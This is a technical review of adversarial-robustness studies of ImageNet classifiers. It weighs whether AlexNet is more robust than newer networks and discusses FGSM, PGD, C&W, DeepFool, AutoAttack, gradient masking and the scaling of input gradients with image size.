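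The formula is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group fitted it to only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These six form the Pareto frontier, meaning no other network in the survey beat any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Choosing networks this way guarantees that robustness falls as accuracy rises, since a network that was better on both would have excluded the other from the frontier. Only the logarithmic shape is a finding, and it rests on fitting two parameters to six points. The fitted line also reaches zero distortion at an accuracy of about 88%, which some current networks match, so it cannot hold for them.

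AlexNet's first place does not depend on the formula, and it does not seem to depend on which images each network classified correctly. The group found the same trend when it repeated the I-FGSM and C&W attacks on the 327 images that all 18 networks got right.

AlexNet's lead is less certain by the ℓ2 measure, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distortion by the number of pixels because the networks take images of different sizes. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distortion grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so dividing by the full number makes networks with large inputs look more fragile than they are. NASNet normally takes images of 331 by 331 pixels, which have 2.1 times as many pixels as AlexNet's 227 by 227 images.

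This matters most for CLEVER, whose scores of a few millionths suggest that the group divided them in the same way. The group's fitted line puts AlexNet's score at 1.9 times NASNet's. Dividing by the square root instead would reduce the ratio to 1.3, and without any division NASNet would score slightly higher. The ℓ∞ results do not have this problem, so they are the better basis for calling AlexNet robust.

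### A newer network with AlexNet's accuracy

The survey also suggests that low accuracy alone does not explain AlexNet's robustness. Su and colleagues found that MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network from 2017, was one of the most vulnerable networks in the survey and easier to attack than AlexNet by every measure. Its accuracy is 59.1%, about two points higher than AlexNet's, and the formula would give it a distortion of 0.036, almost the same as AlexNet's. MobileNet-0.25-128 is much less accurate than either, at 41.5%, and was also less robust than AlexNet.

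Low accuracy alone therefore does not make a network robust. It might still help in combination with something that AlexNet has and MobileNet lacks, and the two networks differ in many ways. AlexNet has 60 million weights, while MobileNet-0.50-160 has 1.4 million. MobileNet also splits its convolutions by channel, uses batch normalisation, and was trained with a different optimiser.

MobileNet's weakness is more surprising given how small its input images are. The 160 in its name is their width in pixels (the survey's table of networks mistakenly lists it as the number of layers). An attacker can change 76,800 values in one of these images, compared with 154,587 in one of AlexNet's, so one would expect MobileNet to be harder to fool. Dividing ℓ2 distortions by the number of pixels also favoured MobileNet.

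The C&W attack has a confidence setting, κ, which is the lead in raw score that the target category must have over all others before the attack counts as successful. Su and colleagues concluded that success rates at high κ do not measure robustness, because the raw scores of different networks cover different ranges, so the same lead is harder to reach in some networks than in others. With κ at 40, for example, the attack almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50-160 in their survey, which taken alone would have made that network look extremely robust.

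### What else changed between AlexNet and NASNet

The survey lists each network's year, size and accuracy but not its training recipe. Most of the missing training details are in the papers that introduced the designs.

| Network | Year | Optimiser | Batch normalisation | Input width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | SGD | No | 224 or 227 |
| VGG-16, VGG-19 | 2014 | SGD | No | 224 |
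| Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) | 2014 | SGD | No | 224 |
| Inception-v2 | 2015 | SGD | Yes | 224 |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | RMSProp | Yes | 299 |
| Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | RMSProp | Yes | 299 |
| ResNet-v2 (three depths) | 2016 | SGD | Yes | 224 |
| DenseNet (three sizes) | 2016 | SGD | Yes | 224 |
| MobileNet (three sizes) | 2017 | RMSProp | Yes | 128, 160 or 224 |
| NASNet | 2017 | RMSProp | Yes | 331 |

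Downloadable weights do not always match the network described in the paper. Su and colleagues took most of their accuracy figures from TF-Slim, a collection of networks that Google published. TF-Slim's version of Inception-v1 includes batch normalisation, although the 2014 design predates it, and its ResNet-v2 weights are for 299-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones.

The older networks AlexNet and VGG were trained with SGD, without batch normalisation and on small inputs. Across the whole table, only batch normalisation follows age closely, appearing in every design from 2015 onwards and in none before. SGD remained in use up to DenseNet. Input width rose for Inception and NASNet, stayed the same for DenseNet and fell for two of the three MobileNets.

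Among the six networks behind the formula, though, all three factors change along with accuracy. AlexNet and the two VGGs combine SGD with small inputs and no batch normalisation. ResNet-v2-152 adds batch normalisation. Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet have batch normalisation, RMSProp and larger images. The fitted line could therefore reflect any of these factors, accuracy, or several of them together. MobileNet-0.50-160 helps a little to separate them, because it has batch normalisation and RMSProp but a small input. It is still vulnerable, so a small input evidently does not protect a network by itself.

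Batch normalisation can be compared more directly, because PyTorch supplies each VGG network both with and without it. Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four such pairs with 11 to 19 layers. They used 1,000 images, one from each category, that every network in the study classified correctly. On average, batch normalisation raised the attack success rate by 3.9 percentage points for FGSM, 1.8 for C&W and 0.6 for PGD.

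These results support the idea that AlexNet benefits from having no batch normalisation, but the effect is small. Success rates were already high and had little room to increase, so comparing minimal distortions might have shown a larger effect. The VGG evidence does not suggest that batch normalisation could account for most of a threefold difference in distortion.

### Surveys in which newer networks did better

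Rozsa, Günther and Boult reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), two years before Su and colleagues. They compared AlexNet, two VGGs, two versions of GoogLeNet and three ResNets. From each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they chose ten images that all eight networks classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the smallest step in a fixed direction that changed the network's classification. The direction came from FGSM, from the gradient without taking its sign, or from a method that also pushes the image towards the most similar category.

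More accurate networks generally needed larger changes to be fooled, and the group concluded that accuracy and robustness go together. AlexNet was the least accurate of the eight networks. On one photograph of a tiger shark, the unsigned gradient changed VGG-16's answer by altering pixels by at most one brightness level. The maximum was three levels for GoogLeNet, five for ResNet-50 and nine for ResNet-152.

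Both groups measured minimal distortion, mostly on networks from the same families. One likely reason their results disagree is that Rozsa and colleagues used training images, while Su and colleagues used validation images. Accurate networks often fit their training images with very high confidence, so an attacker has to change those images more to change the network's answer. This advantage may not carry over to new images.

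The attacks also differed. Rozsa and colleagues calculated the gradient direction once, at the original image, and kept moving in that direction. If that gradient is misleading, the network can look more robust than it is, as with a single FGSM step. I-FGSM largely avoids this problem.

The two studies also defined success differently, which could matter even if both groups' attacks worked perfectly. Rozsa and colleagues accepted any wrong answer, whereas Su and colleagues' main results required the network to give a randomly chosen wrong category. An inaccurate network may give the correct category only a narrow lead over the next most likely one, so a small change is enough to cause some mistake. The same network may need a large change before it gives a particular wrong answer, such as labelling a shark a teapot. AlexNet could then be easy to fool by the first definition and hard to fool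 by the second. FGSM in its usual form is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts, so Su and colleagues' ranking applies less directly to it.

Other surveys seem to contradict Su and colleagues but mostly compare networks within a single family. For example, Juraev and colleagues (2024) found that newer Inception networks were harder to fool. Their attacks succeeded on average 73.3% of the time against Inception-v3, 48.6% against Inception-v4 and 40.2% against Inception-ResNet-v2. This agrees with Su and colleagues, who found that deeper Inception networks were slightly more robust by the ℓ∞ measure, as were deeper ResNets and DenseNets. Robustness can improve from one Inception to the next and still be lower in a typical newer network than in AlexNet, which Juraev and colleagues did not test.

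In preliminary results, Juraev, Abdukhamidov and colleagues (2022, *Depth, Breadth, and Complexity*) also found that PGD succeeded less often on deeper versions of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. Deeper networks also required more noise to fool with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels and needs no gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the benefit of depth. The number of weights had little to do with robustness across seven designs. If depth helps, it cannot explain AlexNet's advantage, since AlexNet has only eight layers.

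The exact percentages in the 2024 study deserve some caution. Su and colleagues' iterative attacks succeeded almost every time against the same three Inception designs, even though they had to make the network predict a particular category. An untargeted attack that fails more than half the time against an undefended network probably used a small ε or too few steps. If so, the percentages still compare the networks under that attack, but they may not hold under a stronger one.

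The effect of the attack is easiest to see in a 2021 survey of four networks, *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, by Jung, Akhtar and Hassan. They ran 16 gradient-based attacks on 1,000 validation images that all four networks classified correctly. The table gives the attacks' success rates, so a lower figure means a more robust network. FGSM and PGD both used an ε of 8, presumably out of 255.

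| Network | Year | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | Average of 16 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 97.7% | 100% | 96.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 66.3% | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Inception-v3 looks much more robust than the other networks under FGSM, but PGD with the same ε fools it just as often as it fools them. Its better average comes largely from the single-step attacks, which failed on 34% to 41% of its images. The PGD results show that small changes capable of fooling it nearly always existed and that a single step often failed to find them, although Jung and colleagues suggest that its complex architecture protects it.

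Their table also does not support an effect of age. VGG-16, the oldest of the four networks, was easier to fool with FGSM than both networks from 2015, and MobileNet, the newest, was the easiest to fool. MobileNet's weakness is one of the few results on which the surveys agree. In the 2024 study, which tested three MobileNets, attacks had the highest average success rate against MobileNetV2, at 97.6%, compared with 92.3% against the small version of MobileNetV3. The small MobileNetV3 is the newer of the two and was more robust, but it was less accurate.

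### Hundreds of networks in 2025

More recent surveys cover enough designs to test whether release year matters. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 published networks, including robustness to FGSM and PGD with ε at 8/255. They calculated the accuracy retained under each attack and took the geometric mean of the two figures. The following are some of the networks they tested that had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet.

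| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Combined retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 57% | 4% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 72% | 2% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 70% | 8% |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 77% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76% | 3% |
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 58% | 1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2016 | 77% | 8% |
| NASNet | 2017 | 83% | 19% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 72% | 2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 78% | 7% |
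| RegNet-Y-8GF | 2020 | 80% | 3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 2022 | 83% | 9% |
| SwinV2-Tiny (transformer) | 2022 | 82% | 4% |

Release year predicts very little of the retained accuracy in this table. Hesse and colleagues did not analyse year, but its rank correlation with retained accuracy here is about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A different selection of networks would give a somewhat different number. Networks from 2020 and 2022 score about the same as AlexNet, and the two highest scores belong to designs from 2015 and 2017. Across all 326 networks, accuracy and robustness had a rank correlation of 0.44, so more accurate networks tended to be more robust. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) also puts a newer design, DenseNet-161, ahead of VGG-16 in a much smaller comparison of networks without adversarial training, on a 100-category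 version of ImageNet.

The table reverses Su and colleagues' order for AlexNet and NASNet, but their formula gives reason to doubt NASNet's 19%. It estimates that pushing NASNet into a random wrong category takes a change of about 2.8 brightness levels, and reaching any wrong category should take less. An attack that may change each pixel by 8 levels should therefore fool NASNet on practically every image. The combined score can hide such a failure. For example, it would be 19% if 60% of correct answers survived FGSM and only 6% survived PGD. NASNet's score may reflect the weakness of single-step attacks at a large ε more than the network's robustness.

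AlexNet and SqueezeNet offer a fairer comparison because their accuracies are almost equal. SqueezeNet retained 1% and AlexNet 4%. BagNet-17, which classifies images from small patches and has the same accuracy as SqueezeNet, also retained 1%. AlexNet did better than other designs of similar accuracy, as it did in Su and colleagues' comparison with MobileNet. However, all these scores are close to zero, and AlexNet's lead is about two images in every hundred, so a smaller ε would test the difference much better.

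Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, on 118 networks, including AlexNet and NASNet. They set ε at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 out of 255 because larger values would have left nothing to compare between most of the networks. They were testing whether networks that resemble human and animal vision are harder to fool, so they did not analyse release year. Average performance on a range of vision tasks predicted robustness poorly, explaining at most 27% of the variation in robust accuracy, and at the largest ε the relationship was not statistically significant.

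Training recipes had a far larger effect than age in Hesse and colleagues' survey. The original ResNet-50 retained 3%, while the same architecture retained 55% when trained with the A1 recipe, which combines 600 passes through the data with stronger augmentation, a different training objective and a newer optimiser. The shorter A2 and A3 recipes gave 49% and 34%. No change of architecture in the table above has nearly as large an effect, and none of these recipes uses adversarial training.

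Most of that improvement disappeared when Hesse and colleagues changed the attack. Across the 19 architectures they compared with and without the A1 recipe, average retained accuracy rose with the recipe from 12% to 47% under FGSM and PGD, but only from 3% to 5% under AutoAttack. A new recipe can evidently make a network much harder to fool with the usual gradient-sign attacks while leaving it nearly as easy to fool with AutoAttack as before. If a survey relies on gradient-sign attacks, readers could mistake such a difference for an effect of architecture or age.

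## Checks with stronger attacks than the fast gradient sign method

FGSM tries only one altered version of each image. If the network classifies that version correctly, another version within the same ε may still fool it, so accuracy under FGSM is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, which can be much lower. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences against adversarial examples and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partially, using perturbations no larger than the designers had claimed their defences could withstand.

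Gradient masking occurs when attacks that follow the gradients fail even though changes that would fool the network exist. Most work on masking concerns deliberate defences, but in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found it in many networks with ordinary training. It could therefore also distort comparisons between AlexNet and its successors.

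### How one gradient step can fail

If the loss curves sharply near the original image, the gradient there may point in a direction that soon stops increasing the loss. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε at 16/256. They used a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network rates least likely. Against an ordinary Inception-v3, it produced an error rate of 69.6%. The error rate rose to 80.0% when they moved the image slightly in a random direction before computing the gradient, and to 86.3% with two gradient steps. A random move contains no information about the network, so it should help only if the gradient at the original image points in an unusually poor direction for an attack.

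Some of this curvature comes from ReLU and pooling layers. A ReLU passes a gradient back only when its input is positive, and a pooling unit passes one back only to the largest value in its neighbourhood. Changing the image can change which ReLUs are active and which values the pooling units select. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the pooling units. The gradient computed before the step was therefore no longer accurate after it.

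A single step can also overshoot. Suppose a network misclassifies an image when each pixel changes by 1 to 5 brightness levels along the FGSM direction, but classifies it correctly at 8 levels. FGSM with ε = 8 tests only the 8-level change, so the image is counted as robust even though a one-level change would have fooled the network.

Another failure comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Write z for the raw scores, p for the probabilities and y for the correct category. The gradient of the usual loss, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out, is

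∇J = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong categories. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and every pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. This alone would not stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers round very small numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 17 in raw score over a single rival is enough to round p_y to exactly 1, and further rounding can reduce the whole gradient to zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged and the network appears robust.

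Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by the same positive number never changes its answers, but it can make the gradient vanish. A defence called defensive distillation had this effect because it trained a network with a softmax that divided the raw scores by a constant, then removed the division when the network was in use. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that FGSM failed against such networks. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label and no gradients, showed that they were not significantly more robust than ordinary ones. One remedy is to rescale the scores before attacking, as the experiments in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) did by setting the median confidence on the test images to 0.95.

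Label leaking is a separate failure that affects networks trained on FGSM images. The attack uses the correct label to decide how to change each image, and the change is so regular that the network can learn to identify the label from it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception-v3 on FGSM images, and it correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images and 88.7% of FGSM images with ε at 8/255. Label leaking cannot explain the scores of an AlexNet with ordinary training. It might explain why a ResNet-50 in the skin-cancer benchmark did 22 points better on FGSM images than on clean ones after adversarial training, if that training used FGSM images.

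### Accuracy that stops falling as ε grows

A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, but accuracy measured under a single-step attack often levels off or rises. Kurakin and colleagues reported the following accuracies for an ordinary Inception-v3, which classified about 78% of clean images correctly.

| ε (out of 255) | One step towards the least likely category | Repeated steps towards the least likely category | Repeated steps away from the correct category |
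|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

Under the one-step attack, accuracy hardly changes while ε grows eightfold. Repeated steps towards the same category reduce accuracy to below 1%, so for nearly all the images that the network still classified correctly after the single step, a change within the allowed size would have fooled it. The error rate under FGSM itself was similarly flat, at 63% to 69% for every ε between 2 and 32. The EfficientNet in the Stevens traffic-sign study also had a flat curve between 0.01 and 0.05, and its accuracy there may also be a poor measure of its true robustness.

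The last column is more surprising, because repeating the steps barely helped when they led away from the correct category. Kurakin and colleagues do not explain this, but vanishing gradients would produce such a pattern, since extra steps cannot change an image whose gradient is zero. The PGD attack in Jung and colleagues' survey fooled Inception-v3 on 99.9% of images. PGD usually starts at a random point near the image, which can be enough to escape a region where the gradient is zero.

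### Unequal errors for old and new networks

Lee and Chandrakasan's results suggest that these failures inflate some networks' scores more than others, which could distort a ranking. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they compared an 11-layer VGG with a 50-layer Wide ResNet, a 2016 variant of ResNet with more filters per layer. They then corrected the attacks for vanishing gradients by aiming at the second most likely category. They also replaced ReLU and pooling with smooth functions when computing gradients. The table gives accuracies with ε at 4/255.

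| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 50.3% | 11.3% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 57.2% | 19.8% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The newer network, a Wide ResNet, looks considerably more robust under plain FGSM, but the older one does better under every other attack in the table. Most of the Wide ResNet's apparent advantage came from vanishing gradients, since correcting for these alone reduced its FGSM accuracy to 3.4%. The correction for ReLU and pooling also lowered the accuracy of Wide ResNets more than that of shallower networks on all three datasets.

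Batch normalisation could mislead in the same way. Adding it to a small CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under FGSM from 19.5% to 28.7%, but after both corrections the network with batch normalisation was slightly worse, at 6.9% compared with 8.7%. (On TinyImageNet, adding it to VGG-11 lowered accuracy under FGSM and PGD alike.)

Lee and Chandrakasan trained the networks in these comparisons without weight decay, which limits the size of the weights and therefore of the raw scores. Correcting for vanishing gradients lowered the small CIFAR-10 network's FGSM accuracy by 8.7 points without weight decay, but by only 4.5 points with it. Masking may therefore be milder in AlexNet and other published networks trained with weight decay.

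Training length also affects accuracy under FGSM. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained the same ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and for 100. With ε at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM was 3% after the shorter training and 43% after the longer. Under PGD and AutoAttack it was 0% after both. The percentages are all multiples of one half, which suggests only about 200 test images, but a 40-point difference is too large to be sampling error. A study that trained one network for longer than another could therefore report a large difference under FGSM even if neither network is more robust.

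This evidence suggests that, on a hard dataset such as ImageNet, FGSM is more likely to overstate the robustness of newer networks than that of AlexNet. AlexNet is less accurate, so its predictions are presumably less often certain enough for the gradient to vanish, and it has fewer layers in which units can switch. But on easy images such as handwritten digits, even an old network's predictions can become almost certain, which may be why FGSM never fooled the AlexNet in the Waterloo study.

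### How stronger attacks avoid these failures

Iterative attacks such as I-FGSM and PGD recompute the gradient after each small step, so they can follow a curved loss and are less likely to jump over a region where the network misclassifies the image. But they can still fail on images where the gradient vanishes if they use the ordinary loss.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, so the tester does not choose an ε. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from a linear classifier, for which the smallest change has an exact formula. For each rival category, the distance to the boundary is the current category's lead in score divided by the length of the difference between the two categories' gradients. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 4 points and "fox" by 6, and the gradient differences have lengths 2 and 6. The distance to the boundary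 is then 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", so the attack moves towards "fox", although "dog" has a higher score than "fox".

Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool works in rounds. In each round, it treats the network as linear around the current image and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary. It stops when the network's answer changes, then enlarges the total change to the image by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. Because DeepFool always moves to the nearest estimated boundary, it may miss a smaller change elsewhere, so its distances are upper limits on the smallest change that would fool the network.

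The C&W attack compares raw scores directly to avoid the softmax problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the attack, reports that with a loss based on softmax probabilities, the average gradient was about 500,000 times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example.

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a weakness in one is less likely to decide the result. Croce and Hein designed it to run without any tuning:

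- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss takes 100 steps and adjusts their size itself. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
- Targeted Auto-PGD does the same with a different loss and aims in turn at nine wrong categories.
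- FAB uses gradients to look for a minimal change, again aiming at nine wrong categories.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

The new loss, the difference of logits ratio, takes the correct category's score minus the highest other score, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. If the correct category scores 20 and the next two score 12 and 10, the loss is −(20 − 12)/(20 − 10), or −0.8. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the loss at −0.8, so large scores no longer make the gradient vanish. The targeted attack uses a slightly different formula.

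Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers that other researchers had presented as robust. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 classifiers. In Gomes's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained normally except for a limit on the size of the gradients used to update its weights kept 54% accuracy under FGSM and 11.5% under PGD, but 0% under AutoAttack.

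### AlexNet's close relative under DeepFool and FGSM

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool and FGSM to measure the robustness of GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They also compared older and newer networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ℓ2 norm of the change as a percentage of the ℓ2 norm of the image. A larger figure means a more robust network.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | DeepFool | FGSM |
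|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 22.6% | 3.0% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12% |

On ImageNet, CaffeNet is harder to fool than GoogLeNet with DeepFool, needing a change 42% larger, but easier to fool with FGSM, where GoogLeNet needs a change 34% larger. FGSM's changes are 13 times as large as DeepFool's for CaffeNet and 25 times as large for GoogLeNet, so FGSM exaggerates the robustness of both networks, and GoogLeNet's by about twice as much.

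The two columns measure slightly different things, however. The DeepFool figure is the average of the smallest changes found for each image. For FGSM, the researchers used the smallest single ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the images, so that figure depends mostly on the images that were hardest to fool. If they counted images misclassified before the attack, FGSM also had to fool fewer additional images to reach 90% on CaffeNet, which began with more errors. These differences, rather than a failure of FGSM, may explain some of the reversal.

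DeepFool is still the better guide to which network small changes can fool, and its result adds evidence that the ImageNet surveys lacked. In Su and colleagues' survey, AlexNet's lead under I-FGSM and C&W came mainly from targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong category. DeepFool only has to change the network's answer, and the AlexNet-type network was still harder to fool. The FGSM column instead resembles the result of Rozsa and colleagues, whose attacks also followed one fixed gradient direction.

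This evidence covers only one later network, and the researchers used pretrained weights for both networks. On CIFAR-10, the older LeNet stays ahead under both attacks, although FGSM reduces its lead from 30% to 8%. This result is consistent with an advantage for older designs but conflicts with the Waterloo study, which ranked the same two designs in the opposite order on the same dataset.

### Reversals among newer networks

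Rankings also reverse between attacks in comparisons that don't involve AlexNet. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 architectures with closely matched recipes and found that vision transformers were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have made the older convolutional design look more robust. AutoAttack includes several kinds of search, so its ranking deserves more weight.

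Changing only ε can also reverse which of two models is more robust. Tang and colleagues compared DeiT, a vision transformer from 2020, with ResNeXt, a 2016 convolutional successor to ResNet. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt at ε = 0.5/255 but less robust at ε = 2/255.

Such a crossing can be real, but it may also appear because PGD failed to find perturbations that would fool the network at the larger ε. Tang and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it withstood every attack in their set. By that measure, a standard vision transformer scored 22% at the smallest attack strengths and 0.06% at the middle ones, where ε was 2/255. With so few images surviving all the attacks, any sizeable difference under PGD at 2/255 may come mostly from images on which another attack would have fooled the network.

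### Signs of gradient masking

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out checks for researchers who test defences. They advise against relying on FGSM alone because it "was never intended to be a strong attack". Although they wrote for designers of defences, most of the checks apply equally well to ordinary networks:

- An iterative attack should succeed more often than a single step. If it doesn't, it may be stuck or wrongly programmed.
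- Attacks with full knowledge of the network should beat black-box attacks, which do not use its gradients. If a black-box attack does better, masking is likely.
- A larger ε should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit on the change it should always succeed. On a 0 to 1 scale, an ε of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into plain grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack needed more steps.

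Passing these checks does not prove that the measured robustness is real. Athalye and colleagues, who proposed several of the same signs, warned that the signs may not catch every case of masking. When an iterative attack does far better than FGSM, the model passes the check in the list, but such a large gap is a reason to doubt the FGSM score, and Gomes treats it as a further sign of masking. The ResNet-18 that Gomes trained for 100 epochs kept 43% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under SPSA, a black-box attack.

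Carlini and colleagues presented the guidelines as a living document, and the version of 18 February 2019 lists the flaws that were common then. Researchers were still arguing over these checks in 2024, when *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* described how correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. According to a reply printed in the same paper, iterative attacks need not do better than single-step ones, because common implementations continue to alter images that the network already misclassifies. Iterative attacks can indeed lose successes this way, since a later step may return an image to its correct category. A tester can avoid the problem by counting the attack as successful if any of its steps fooled the network.

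### The checks applied to AlexNet

The table covers the comparisons that most favour AlexNet or a close variant of it.

| Comparison | Result for AlexNet | Iterative attack | Gradient-free attack | Success with large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (road signs) | First of three | None reported | None reported | Not tested beyond ε = 0.1 |
| Ben Daya and colleagues (digits and small photographs) | Among the hardest to fool on digits | Used | Used, changing one pixel | Failed for one AlexNet on digits |
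| Su and colleagues (ImageNet) | First of 18 | Passed | None | Passed |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (ImageNet) | Ahead of GoogLeNet | Passed, with DeepFool | None | Passed, with DeepFool |

The claim about road signs has the weakest support because Zhu and colleagues' ranking rests on FGSM. AlexNet's true lead would be larger if FGSM exaggerated the newer networks' robustness, but it could disappear if FGSM exaggerated AlexNet's. Running PGD and Square Attack on the same three sets of weights would help settle this without further training.

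The ImageNet results are much stronger evidence. Su and colleagues' FGSM results would have failed a basic check, because the attack succeeded less often as ε grew. But their ranking is based on I-FGSM and C&W, which pass that check. C&W also uses raw scores, so vanishing softmax gradients are unlikely to explain why AlexNet ranked first. DeepFool results for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet show the same pattern.

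Neither ImageNet study used a gradient-free attack, so all their attacks could share a weakness. Hoak and colleagues' 2025 survey tested AlexNet with AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Comparing AlexNet with later networks at the survey's smallest ε, 0.25/255, would further test AlexNet's lead.

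## Mathematical analysis of input gradients, image size and accuracy

The damage from a small enough attack depends on how steeply the loss changes with each input value. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) calculated how steep this should be before training, then measured it in trained networks. The paper found that before training, image size matters a great deal and architecture hardly matters. If the same held after training, AlexNet's few layers and large filters could not explain its results.

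### The square-root law

To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all n inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that this increase would grow in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that people choose smaller starting weights for a network as n grows, which this prediction doesn't take into account.

Take a single neuron whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with inputs of typical size 1. To keep the output at a typical size of 1 as well, the usual practice is to draw the weights at random with a variance of 1/n, so each weight has a typical size of 1/√n. FGSM moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the n small pushes add up:

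ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) ≈ ε · n · 1/√n = ε√n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 by 32, so the predicted change in the output is √49 = 7 times as large. With normally distributed weights and an ε of 0.01, the attack changes the output by about 0.44 for the small image and 3.1 for the large one. This is enough to reverse the sign of the output about a third of the time for the small image and nearly always for the large one.

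Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same law holds for deep networks built from ReLUs and linear connections, including convolutions, under these assumptions:

- A ReLU follows every neuron after the input and blocks half of the signals, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through the same layer twice.
- Every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of connections into its neuron. This is He initialisation, a standard choice since 2015.
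- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input has the same set of connection counts along its paths to the output. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the edges of the image.

The proof sums over the paths from one input to one output. Each path contributes the product of its weights to the gradient, provided all its ReLUs are active. In the average squared gradient, each connection contributes a factor of 1/k, where k is the number of connections into the neuron, because the weight has variance 2/k and the connection is active half the time. With n inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, there are m paths, each contributing 1/(n·m), so the total is 1/n. A second hidden layer of m neurons gives m² paths, each contributing 1/(n·m·m), and the total is again 1/n. The typical size of the gradient is therefore 1/√n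 per input, regardless of the network's width and depth, and the sum of these sizes over all inputs grows as √n.

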